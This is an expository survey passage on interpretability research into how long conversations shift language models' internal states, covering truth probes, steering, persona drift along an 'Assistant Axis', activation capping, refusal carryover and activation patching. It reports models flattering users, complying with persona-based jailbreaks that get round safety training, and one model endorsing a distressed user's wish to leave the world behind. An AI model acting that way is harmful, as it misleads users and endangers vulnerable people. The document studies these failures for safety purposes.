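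A different kind of probe gave a less stable picture. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction without any labels for truth. It takes two opposite versions of each statement, assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises a quantity that Schouten and colleagues write, for a single pair, as

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the empty solution in which both are 0.5 by giving it a penalty of 0.25, compared with only 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property present in one version and absent from the other can satisfy it.

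The researchers ran this search 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions correctly in an empty chat. After the conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on the questions about consciousness and chakras. In many runs they also did worse than chance on generic questions, which the supervised probe still classified well. Failure on generic questions suggests that the direction has stopped working as a probe, so reversals found with this method are harder to interpret.

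### Steering that reversed its effect

To influence the answer itself, Lampinen and colleagues trained a separate regression on the token just before the answer, again using generic questions in empty chats and after opposite day. They used the regression to find the direction that best predicted whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", then added a vector along it while the model processed the questions about consciousness and chakras.

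In an empty chat, steering made "Yes" more likely on both sets of questions, as intended. It had a similar effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely.

A vector added to the residual stream reaches the output directly, because every layer only adds to the stream, and it also changes what the later layers add. If we ignore normalisation, the direct effect changes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores by the same amount in every context. The reversal must therefore come from the later layers, which responded differently to the same vector after the chakra conversation.

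Anyone who wants to control a model by steering should test the vector in the contexts where it will be used, because the consciousness result shows that a vector that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The experiment does not show that the factuality direction from the main study drives the model's answers, because that direction comes from a different token and may play a different role.

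### Reading the state before the answer

Because the main readings came from the answer token, they leave open whether the state had changed before the reply began. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took readings at the last token of the prompt, before any output. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on statements with and without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. In each case, they instructed the model once to support the statement and once to refute it, and used the correct label to decide which state counted as true. They define a truth vector as

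v = a_true − a_false

and measure the angle θ between its versions with context (v_c) and without context (v_n):

cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle levelled off in most cases but grew again in some. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

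These results show that context changes the state before the answer, but the angle is less related to truth than its name suggests. For a true statement, v runs from the "refute" state to the "support" state, and for a false statement it runs the other way. Because the label is the same with and without the passage, changing the label would reverse both vectors without changing the angle between them. The angle therefore measures how context alters the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, and can't show that the model has switched from representing the statement as false to representing it as true.

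The experiments with Gemma were also limited to one source conversation per topic. Lampinen and colleagues add that posing a question might itself change the role the model takes on, and they did not identify the mechanism behind the reversal.

A probe's readings may also change because the probe no longer measures the same thing, rather than because the model's state has changed. One way to check is to test whether the probe still separates the two ends of its scale later in the conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) did this at turns 2 to 10 with probes for properties such as wellbeing and focus. The probes separated the two ends in all 32 combinations of model and property, and the separation was significant in 31. In the Gemma experiments, the generic questions are a partial check. The probe still classifies basic facts correctly after a chakra conversation, but this doesn't show that it still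 measures the same thing on questions about chakras.

### Role-play or a changed belief

The reversal has two main interpretations. In the role-play interpretation, which Lampinen and colleagues favour, the conversation establishes a character and the model represents answers by how well they fit that character, while its information about the facts remains available. In the belief interpretation, the model treats the conversation as evidence and revises its estimate of what is true. Both interpretations concern only the current context.

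*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a formal version of the belief reading. In this model, text in the context acts as evidence about underlying concepts, steering shifts the starting belief, and a combination of the two can produce sharp transitions. The simplest version adds evidence on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds after the conversation = log-odds before it + sum of the evidence

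Suppose a claim starts at log-odds of −4, a probability of about 2%, and each turn adds 1. After two turns the probability is 12%, after four it is 50%, and after six it is 88%. If steering added 2 at the start, the probability would reach 50% after two turns instead of four. On this reading, a change that looks sudden may come from evidence that built up steadily.

Some of the experiments fit both readings equally well. Replayed conversations and conversations the model held itself should have similar effects if they contain similar evidence or establish a similar character. Explicit fiction should have little effect under either reading, because a story is poor evidence about the world and does not make the model one of its characters.

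The two-sided argument separates the readings better. Role-play predicts a swing each time the model changes sides. Accumulating evidence also predicts movement in both directions, but opposing arguments of equal strength cancel out. If a claim starts at log-odds of −4 and successive arguments alternately add 1 and subtract 1, it only moves between −4 and −3. To reverse the ranking each time, a single message would have to outweigh the model's initial confidence. The observed swings therefore fit role-play more easily, but they don't rule out the belief reading if single messages can have that large an effect. The correcting turn is ambiguous because it introduces both a new role, the critic, and new evidence, the critique.

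Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, distinguish four meanings of "belief": stating a claim, defending it when challenged, reasoning from it and representing it as true. The Gemma experiments measured whether the model stated the claim and whether it represented the claim as true. A model that is only playing a role should give up the claim more easily under pressure and use it less in other reasoning.

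To test this, the researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to take on the characters of 15 historical figures or types. They compared falsehoods that each character would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an aether carries light waves. The researchers set up the character either in a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation, or through up to 32 question-and-answer pairs with biographical details. The model adopted the character's identity in every reply with the system prompt and in about half of replies with 32 pairs.

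In both versions, the truth probe's scores for the believed falsehoods rose relative to those for the rejected ones, but the shift was small and the absolute scores of the two groups stayed close together. In Qwen3 8B, the relative gain was 1.18 after biographical pairs that matched the character, but slightly negative after pairs from other characters (−0.27) or from Wikipedia (−0.16). The effect in this model therefore came from the specific character, not from the length or format of the context.

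The small shift does not simply mean that the probe was insensitive, because Sturgeon and colleagues measured a larger one in a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. In that model, false statements about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training Llama on answers in a historical character's voice moved the falsehoods that character believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the in-character model. In one example, a model trained to speak as Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When the user replies that many experts disagree, it says that it is no physicist and withdraws the claim while staying in character.

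These findings support the role-play reading but seem to conflict with the complete reversal in Gemma. The content of the context may explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs that suggested who the character was without arguing for the disputed claims, whereas the AI in the chakra conversation promotes the ideas the questions ask about. The two studies also used different models and trained their probes differently. The position of the test statement probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues placed statements in the user's message but got similar results when they moved them to the model's own turn.

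A probe's score can also change for reasons that fit neither interpretation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether first answers were correct and left it unchanged as the conversation continued. Qwen2.5 7B kept 81 wrong answers to trivia questions when asked to answer again. These answers came from 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them, although the user had supplied no evidence and no role. The score also rose when a wrong answer became correct, and fell when a correct answer became wrong. Tran describes this as a link between the score and the answer the model keeps. Llama 3 8B gave some support for this pattern, but in four other models it did not hold for new questions. Tran also averaged the scores over the words of the answer, so they too come from after the reply had begun.

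The most direct challenge to the factuality probe in the Gemma experiments is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). They collected 8,916 responses from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, with half of the responses from characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same character description, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the description. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed. Further tests showed that probes often follow some other property that usually accompanies truth: how likely the response is, whether it complies with an instruction, or whether it matches the character's beliefs.

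The opposite-day examples deal with the expected answer but not with the character's beliefs. The table adds a third number, s, to the earlier simplified case, where s is +1 if the character sincerely believes the answer is true and −1 otherwise. The values are for the true answer to a question about the conversation's subject.

| Context | True (t) | Expected (e) | Sincerely held (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
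| Empty chat | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Opposite day | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chakra conversation | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so s equals t in both training contexts, and the regression could fit its training data equally well using either one. If it used s, the margin would reverse after the chakra conversation even if the model's representation of the facts had not changed.

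von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It separated true from false answers better than the older probes did, even while the models played characters who deny the facts. This suggests that information about the truth can survive role-play along a direction that other probes miss. The characters came from one-line system prompts, though, so the result may not carry over to a role that develops over many turns. Applying the new probe to Gemma 3 27B after the replayed chakra conversation would test this directly. The role-play reading predicts that it would still rank the true answers first, and the belief reading predicts that its margin would reverse as well.

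## Tracking the internal state from turn to turn

Most of the readings described so far come from the end of a conversation, so they show where a model's internal state ended up but not how it got there. The state might move a little further with every turn, or it might mostly follow the latest user message, in which case a change of subject would undo much of the shift. A developer could counter a steady build-up by limiting chat length, but that would achieve little if a single message can set the state.

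A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let p be the projection of the state onto some direction:

p after this turn = c × p after the previous turn + effect of the latest message

If c is 0, the state depends only on the latest message, and if c is 1, the effects of all messages persist in full and add up. Suppose each message has an effect of −1. With c = 0, p is −1 after every turn, and with c = 1 it is −15 after 15 turns. With c = 0.5, it goes from −1 to −1.5 to −1.75 and levels off at −2. The value of c only summarises how persistent the state appears to be, because a transformer can draw on all earlier tokens rather than passing one number from turn to turn.

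### The Assistant Axis

To follow a state through a conversation, researchers need a direction that keeps roughly the same meaning throughout. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its default persona, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to play. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

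Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, ranging from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts that told them to play it, giving 1,200 replies. A judge model rated whether each reply was fully in the role, partly in it or not in it at all. They then averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all reply tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and called each average a role vector. After they dropped averages based on fewer than ten replies, 377 to 463 role vectors remained per model.

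Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators and consultants. When the models answered the same questions as themselves, their average state lay almost at the consultant end, only 3% of the full range from the edge. On the other nine of the ten strongest directions, it lay well inside the range. The Assistant Axis is a simple difference:

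axis = average default state − average of the full role-play vectors

The difference points in much the same direction as the strongest component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the difference because the strongest component may not separate assistant-like roles from the rest in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, it did not separate them clearly.

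Steering gave some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When Qwen had a system prompt to act as an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers added a vector pointing away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that gave them a harmful persona to get around their safety training.

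The axis is still a rough scale. All the persona directions together account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' states on ordinary chats, and a low position doesn't identify the character a model is playing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis as a measuring scale, not as the one true Assistant direction. The readings are also averages over whole replies, so they partly reflect their wording.

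### Drift in conversations of up to 15 turns

Lu and colleagues next had language models play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They wrote five user profiles for each domain and 20 topics for each profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The models under test had no system prompt.

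In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed near the Assistant end, although Gemma moved away from it somewhat in writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI, all three models moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. Persona drift is this movement of a model's state and behaviour away from its trained assistant character. The number of turns can't explain the drift, because the models barely moved in coding conversations with as many turns.

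The instructions told the simulated user that the purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", which may have produced more drift than ordinary users would. The simulated coding users had the same instruction, so it can't by itself explain the difference between domains. Each point on the curves averages only the conversations that lasted that long, and some points may average as few as ten, so the later part of a curve may describe a different mix of conversations from the earlier part.

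Models may not stay stable in much longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations and reports that the behaviour of some drifted during long sessions of coding by AI agents. The drift mainly affected how the models described themselves and their writing style. The benchmark measures behaviour rather than internal states, and it replays sessions from other models, so it doesn't show whether the 23 models would drift in their own sessions. Compaction, in which software replaces old parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift. A single reminder of the intended role largely restored the usual assistant style. This suggests that recent text can outweigh a long history, although the reminder also raised scores in models that had hardly drifted.

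### Does the latest message set the position?

To test what predicts a model's position on the axis, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into vectors with a separate embedding model, then used regression to predict the position of each reply from the message before it. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

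The conclusion may be right, but these two figures don't establish it. Successive messages in a conversation resemble each other, so the latest message also contains a good deal of information about the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the latest message depends on the conversation. Two invented models with opposite assumptions about memory show how much this resemblance matters.

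In the model without memory (c = 0), the position is the effect of the latest message plus noise. Suppose the message effects make up 70% of the variance, and the effects of neighbouring messages correlate at 0.6 because users stay on one subject. The message then explains 70% of the variation in position. Its share of the variation in the change is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² / [2 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) + 2 × 0.3] = 0.112 / 1.16 ≈ 0.10

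In the model with full accumulation (c = 1), half the conversations move the state by −1 every turn for 15 turns, and the other half leave it at 0. Each reading has independent noise with a variance of 1. The only information in the latest message is which kind of conversation it belongs to. The average positions of the two kinds are −8 and 0, so the kind of conversation accounts for 16 of the total variance of 26.3 in the readings. It accounts for 0.25 of the variance of 2.25 in the change from one reply to the next.

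| | Position explained by the latest message | Change explained by the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| Invented model without memory | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Invented model with full accumulation | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |

Both models fit the measurements. A regression on both the previous position and the message would be more informative, and an experiment that placed the same message after different histories would be better still.

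One case study gives more direct evidence. A user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position fell far from the Assistant end. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough explanations, the position returned to the normal range, even though the original instruction was still in the context. In half of the runs, Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

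This pattern doesn't fit full accumulation, since practical questions reversed the shift. But the reversal took several turns, and Qwen still complied in the other half of the runs, so the earlier turns kept some influence. The evidence comes from a single conversation, and the user's questions were not in random order.

### Position and harm in the next turn

To test whether drift matters for safety, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns. They followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and compared the model's position in the first turn with the share of harmful replies in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Farther from that end, the particular role made a large difference.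 "Angel" and "demon" were at a similar distance from it, but models complied more often when playing the demon.

This is weak evidence that a state persists from one turn to the next. The role prompt was presumably still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so it could have influenced both replies separately. Removing the role prompt before the second turn, and keeping only the first question and its reply, would have isolated the effect of the earlier turn.

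### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift while a model was running. Their method, activation capping, changes the state only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the state at one token and layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. Although the method is called capping, this form sets a lower limit on the projection. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted.

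Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which was close to the average for the models' normal replies.

Capping reduced harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so even a 60% reduction would leave more than a quarter of them successful. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller, or the loss of capability greater,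 on new prompts.

They then reran several conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but capping at every token. In one of the original conversations, Llama came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised the user's messages as signs of serious distress. But capping also changed all the earlier replies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correcting the current state from the effect of reading a healthier conversation. Capping only the final reply in the original conversation would separate the two.

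### What carries a role from one reply to the next

A model playing a character may not stay in the corresponding internal state throughout the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment with one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which Qwen takes on a persona called Aura. The experimenters measured the projection onto the Assistant Axis while the model processed the user's messages, once after normal replies and once after capped ones. The readings were nearly identical, although the model's normal replies were in the persona of Aura and its capped replies were in that of the usual assistant.

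The experimenters suggest that the persona is active only while the model writes its own replies, and that attention may rebuild it each time from the stored keys and values of earlier replies. This fits how transformers use earlier turns, but the experiment used only one conversation. Lu and colleagues also derived the axis from the model's own replies, so on user text the projection may measure something else, such as the kind of person who is writing.

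Earlier turns aren't always enough to restore a role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an AI agent whose software had lost the persona's system-level instructions but kept the conversation. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated "Paul" as a third party and denied that it could talk to the user through Discord, a chat service. In *Slot Machines* (2026), a probing study, users and models took turns describing people or things. Information carried over slightly more strongly from the user's description to the model's next reply than in the other direction. The study tested descriptions rather than personas, but if the same holds for personas, it would help explain why the latest user message has so much influence.

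### Carryover as a two-state chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied carryover, their term for the tendency of a behaviour in one turn to recur in the next. They looked at refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each of six question sets.

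The researchers took the questions from existing datasets and arranged them so that similar questions followed one another. Each conversation opened with a demonstration, such as a harmful request and the reply "I refuse to answer that question." A program then labelled the model's replies by matching words and phrases. For refusals, these included common words such as "don't" and "cannot". In a manual check of 900 replies across all the behaviours, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

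Simhi and colleagues treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the current one. Here the two outcomes are "refused" and "did not refuse". These are the figures for SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the three models:

| Previous turn | Probability of refusing next | Probability of not refusing next |
|---|---|---|
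| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Did not refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of this matrix measures carryover. It is the sum of the two probabilities of staying the same, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous turn made no difference, the probability of refusing would be the same number p in both rows, and the trace would be p + (1 − p) = 1, however often the model refused. The maximum is 2, for a model that never changes its behaviour.

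The excess over 1 equals the difference that the previous turn makes to the probability of refusal, 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. In a Markov chain, this difference shrinks by the same factor at each further step, so a refusal two turns back makes a difference of 0.57² ≈ 0.32, and one five turns back makes a difference of 0.06. When Simhi and colleagues tested longer histories, turns two or three back had some additional influence, but much less than the latest one. Even if the results are taken at face value, a turn's effect fades within a few turns rather than building up.

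### The angle between refusing and complying

To connect this with internal states, Simhi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. They averaged the states separately for answers with and without the behaviour and measured the angle between the two averages. They then repeated the experiment with the questions in random order. The results below are averages over the three models.

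| Behaviour and question set | Trace, similar questions together | Trace, shuffled | Angle, similar questions together | Angle, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 52° | 53° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 42° | 41° |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 22° | 21° |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 25° | 26° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 11° | 10° |
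| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 11° | 11° |

When similar questions were kept together, the trace and the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and question set. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a "geometric trap", in which switching from one behaviour to the other is harder for a model when the two average states are further apart.

The 18 points are weaker evidence for the correlation than 18 independent points would be, because they cluster by behaviour. Refusal has a high trace and a large angle in every model, while hallucination is low on both. There are effectively only three behaviours to compare, and they differ in many other ways. For example, refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", whereas right and wrong answers to trivia questions both begin with many different names. A state read at the first answer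 token would therefore separate refusals from other replies more clearly than it separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation.

Shuffling the questions removed most of the carryover but left the angles almost unchanged. The models switched freely between refusing and complying in the shuffled conversations, so a large angle can't be enough to stop a model from switching. The angle seems to measure how differently a model represents refusing and complying, which is a fairly stable property of the model and the question set.

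Simhi and colleagues also measured how far the state rotated when a model changed its behaviour between turns. On average, it rotated 77% of the angle between the average states for the two behaviours. They take this as a sign that the state keeps a trace of the previous turn, but borderline questions could produce the same result. When similar questions follow each other, a switch from refusing to answering will often happen at a question that the model only just refuses or only just answers. The state for such a question would lie between the two averages even if the question were the first in the chat.

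### Could the questions explain the persistence?

The order of the questions can also produce a high trace when nothing carries over between turns. A model with no memory might refuse every question about weapons and answer every question about medicine. If it is asked ten questions about weapons and then ten about medicine, nine of the ten turns that follow a refusal are also refusals, and all nine turns that follow an answer are also answers. The trace is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, which by this measure would be very strong carryover. With the same questions in random order, the trace would be about 1.

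Shuffling therefore removes the apparent carryover even when earlier turns have no effect on the model's replies. Simhi and colleagues conclude that unrelated context weakens the influence of earlier turns. That is possible, since attention may draw more on earlier turns that resemble the current question, but they would see the same result if similar questions tend to get similar replies. The overall refusal rate slightly supports this second explanation. The averaged probabilities imply that the models refused about 77% of SORRY-Bench requests in the sorted conversations and 73% in the shuffled ones, so shuffling mainly changed where in the conversations the refusals fell.

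The obvious control is to ask every question in a fresh chat as well. Simhi and colleagues did not do this, and because each conversation opens with a demonstration, not even the first real question comes without a history. With fresh-chat answers, the effect of history would be

(trace − 1) − (b₁ − b₀)

where b₁ is the share of questions following a refusal that the model also refuses in a fresh chat, and b₀ is the same share for questions that follow a reply without a refusal. Suppose b₁ is 0.85 and b₀ is 0.40. The questions alone would then account for 0.45 of the 0.57, leaving 0.12 for the conversation. If b₁ and b₀ were equal, the conversation would account for all of it. To find out whether the earlier question or the model's reply to it was responsible, researchers would also have to change the reply and keep the question.

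Simhi and colleagues ran a test close to this control, using only Llama. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones recurred in different conversations, and kept those that appeared both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The two probabilities of staying the same added up to 1.17 for SORRY-Bench and 1.05 for Do-Not-Answer, compared with three-model averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The sums were 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy and 1.03 for both hallucination sets.

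All six sums are above 1, so the previous turn probably has some effect. But the sum for refusal exceeds 1 by much less than in the main experiment, and refusal no longer stands out as the most persistent behaviour. Part of the difference may come from Llama or from the selection of questions.

Another analysis of Llama's replies also shows that conversation history changed some answers, but that most repeated questions had the same outcome every time. Of the SORRY-Bench questions that came up more than once in the sorted conversations, Llama refused about 10% on some occasions but not on others. The outcome also varied for 16% of repeated Do-Not-Answer questions and 33% of repeated sycophancy questions in which the user was right but unsure. The models always chose the most probable next token, so these differences should come from the context rather than from random sampling. The percentages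 may be too low, because a question that appeared only two or three times had few chances to vary.

### Fitting the findings together

The two studies' data are compatible, although one study emphasises the latest message and the other the persistence of past behaviour. The amount by which the trace exceeds 1 corresponds to c in the equation at the start of this section. For refusal, this excess is 0.57 or 0.59 in the main experiment, and 0.17 or 0.05 in Llama when the question stays the same. A small but positive c would also fit the insider-trading conversation, in which practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual persona over several turns. Recent text also seems to have had a strong influence in Lampinen and colleagues' two-sided argument, where the model's representation of the facts shifted back and forth with each change of role.

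If c is small, the gradual drift in therapy-like conversations needs another explanation. The user's messages may become more intense. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user grows attached to Llama, and Llama eventually replies that it has "never interacted with anyone like you before". Such a reply encourages the user to send a more personal message, which moves the model further from the Assistant end. The drift would then build up mainly in the text of the conversation, and the model's state at each turn would follow that text.

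Under this explanation, a fixed limit on the number of turns would miss a user whose first message is already intense, and would interrupt long coding sessions for little reason. Changing the subject could quickly reverse the drift, but the model might drift again as soon as the old subject returned.

An experiment could separate the influence of the history from that of the latest message by combining histories and final messages that don't normally go together. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) used part of this method, placing the same test questions after dialogues of different lengths and comparing the replies. To compare internal states instead, a researcher could take a therapy-like history and a coding history of equal length, end each with the same coding question or the same personal disclosure, and measure the model's position on the Assistant Axis just before it replies. If the latest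 message sets the state, the position would depend on that message and hardly at all on the history. If the state accumulates, a coding question after the therapy-like history would still give a low position, and the gap between the two histories would widen as they got longer.

### Attractors in the text of model-to-model debates

This kind of feedback can have a large effect when two language models talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Debates between two copies of the same model began in similar ways but gradually moved towards an end point characteristic of that model. Selected debates did so again when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds. Ko and Geiping call these end points attractors, after the states that a physical system settles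 into.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies from their separate debates with themselves. Results ranged from 68.0% closer to 1.3% further apart. Some models also moved toward their partners more than others did. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself and 1 means it ends where its partner would have, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. The GPT-4.1 nano figure is less reliable because that model had only one partner in the 17 pairings. Partners of Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

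The evidence that every model has its own separate end region is also weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and treat any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points is

(distance between the centres)² + spread of the first group + spread of the second group

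so the ratio is above 1 even when the centres coincide, as long as the second group has any spread. For two overlapping groups of equal spread it is 2, and four of the eight models score below that. The case for separate regions therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the repeated debates.

Ko and Geiping describe these movements as trajectories in "latent space", but they tracked the debating models' written replies, not their internal states. A separate sentence encoder, SBERT, turned each reply into 384 numbers, and all the distances are between those sets of numbers. This method works with closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't record. A debate could drift in this space because each model carries a changed state forward, or because each one responds afresh to an increasingly unusual message. Some of the models, including Qwen 3.5 9B, have open weights, so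 researchers could repeat those debates and record the residual stream before each reply.

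## Testing whether the internal shift causes the changed answer

A long conversation may shift a model's internal state along some direction and also change its answer without one causing the other, because both depend on the same earlier text. For example, the conversation could move the factuality projection through one set of attention heads and change the answer through another. The shift might then predict the answer in every conversation tested, even though undoing it would leave the answer unchanged.

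The changed answer could also cause the internal shift. A model might settle on "No" in its middle layers and only afterwards develop the state that a probe classifies as factual for "No". Editing the text doesn't resolve this. By replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and keeping the user messages the same, Li and colleagues could show that the replies affected the final answer, but not which internal states carried the effect. Researchers have to change the states themselves to find that out.

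### Copying states from one run into another

The usual method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure, which works like this for a question asked in an empty chat and after a conversation:

1. Choose a self-contained question that the model answers differently after the conversation.
2. Run the model on the question in an empty chat. Save the residual stream at every layer, for each token of the question and of the marker that opens the reply.
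3. Run the model on the same question after the conversation and record how strongly it favours each answer.
4. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the state at one layer and token with the saved state from the empty chat. The later layers then continue from the copied state.
5. Compare the result with both unpatched runs, and repeat for other layers and tokens.

The researcher has to match tokens by counting from the end, because the question's fifth token might be at position 5 in the empty chat and position 5,005 after the conversation. Models with rotary position encoding apply position only when they compute queries and keys, so a copied vector gets its new position. In GPT-2, the residual stream contains a large positional part, so copying a vector would also copy its old position.

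An empty chat has no tokens that correspond to those from earlier turns, so it provides no states to copy into them. It can help to use saved states from an unrelated conversation of the same length instead. If the original answer then returns, it can't be because the effect of length was removed.

### How much of the answer returns

Before the softmax, a model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. For a yes/no question, a convenient measure is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". The effect of a patch is then

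share restored = (patched score − conversation score) / (empty-chat score − conversation score)

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use this formula to study how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. Suppose the score is +3 in the empty chat, −2 after the conversation and +1.5 after patching. The patch has restored

(1.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3.5 / 5 = 70%

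of the difference. The figure depends on the measure. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the three scores correspond to probabilities of "Yes" of 95%, 12% and 82%, so the same patch restores 84% of the difference in probability. If the researcher only counts answers, it restores 100%, because the model says "Yes" again. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference in logits, since the layers' contributions to it roughly add up. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

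A patch can also appear to work because it damages the model. If the copied state made the model equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No", the score would move from −2 to about 0, and the formula would give 40%, as if the patch had partly restored the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately, to confirm that the original answer became more likely and not only that the new one became less likely.

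Another check is to apply the patch when there is nothing to restore. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) examines how a model responds when other AI agents assert wrong answers. The experimenters patched ten layers under each condition, using 400 questions. When several agents were wrong, copying in states from an unpressured run raised the probability of the correct answer, with most of the rise between layers 14 and 18. When all the agents were right, the patch had almost no effect, so it did not favour correct answers by itself.

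The formula becomes unreliable when a conversation hardly changes the score. If the score fell only from 3 to 2.9, a chance increase of 0.1 would count as full restoration. Researchers can leave out questions with such small changes, but the result then applies only to questions whose answers changed. They can also fit a single slope across all questions instead of calculating a ratio for each question and averaging the ratios.

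### Copying in the opposite direction

Researchers can also copy a state from the conversation into the empty chat to test whether it can change the answer without the rest of the conversation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose the original answer needs two components and the conversation has altered both. Copying one component's state from the empty chat into the conversation won't restore the answer, but copying either one's altered state into the empty chat will break it. If either component were enough by itself, the first copy would restore the answer and the second would have no effect.

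Other parts of the network may also compensate for a disruption, which can make the disrupted component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

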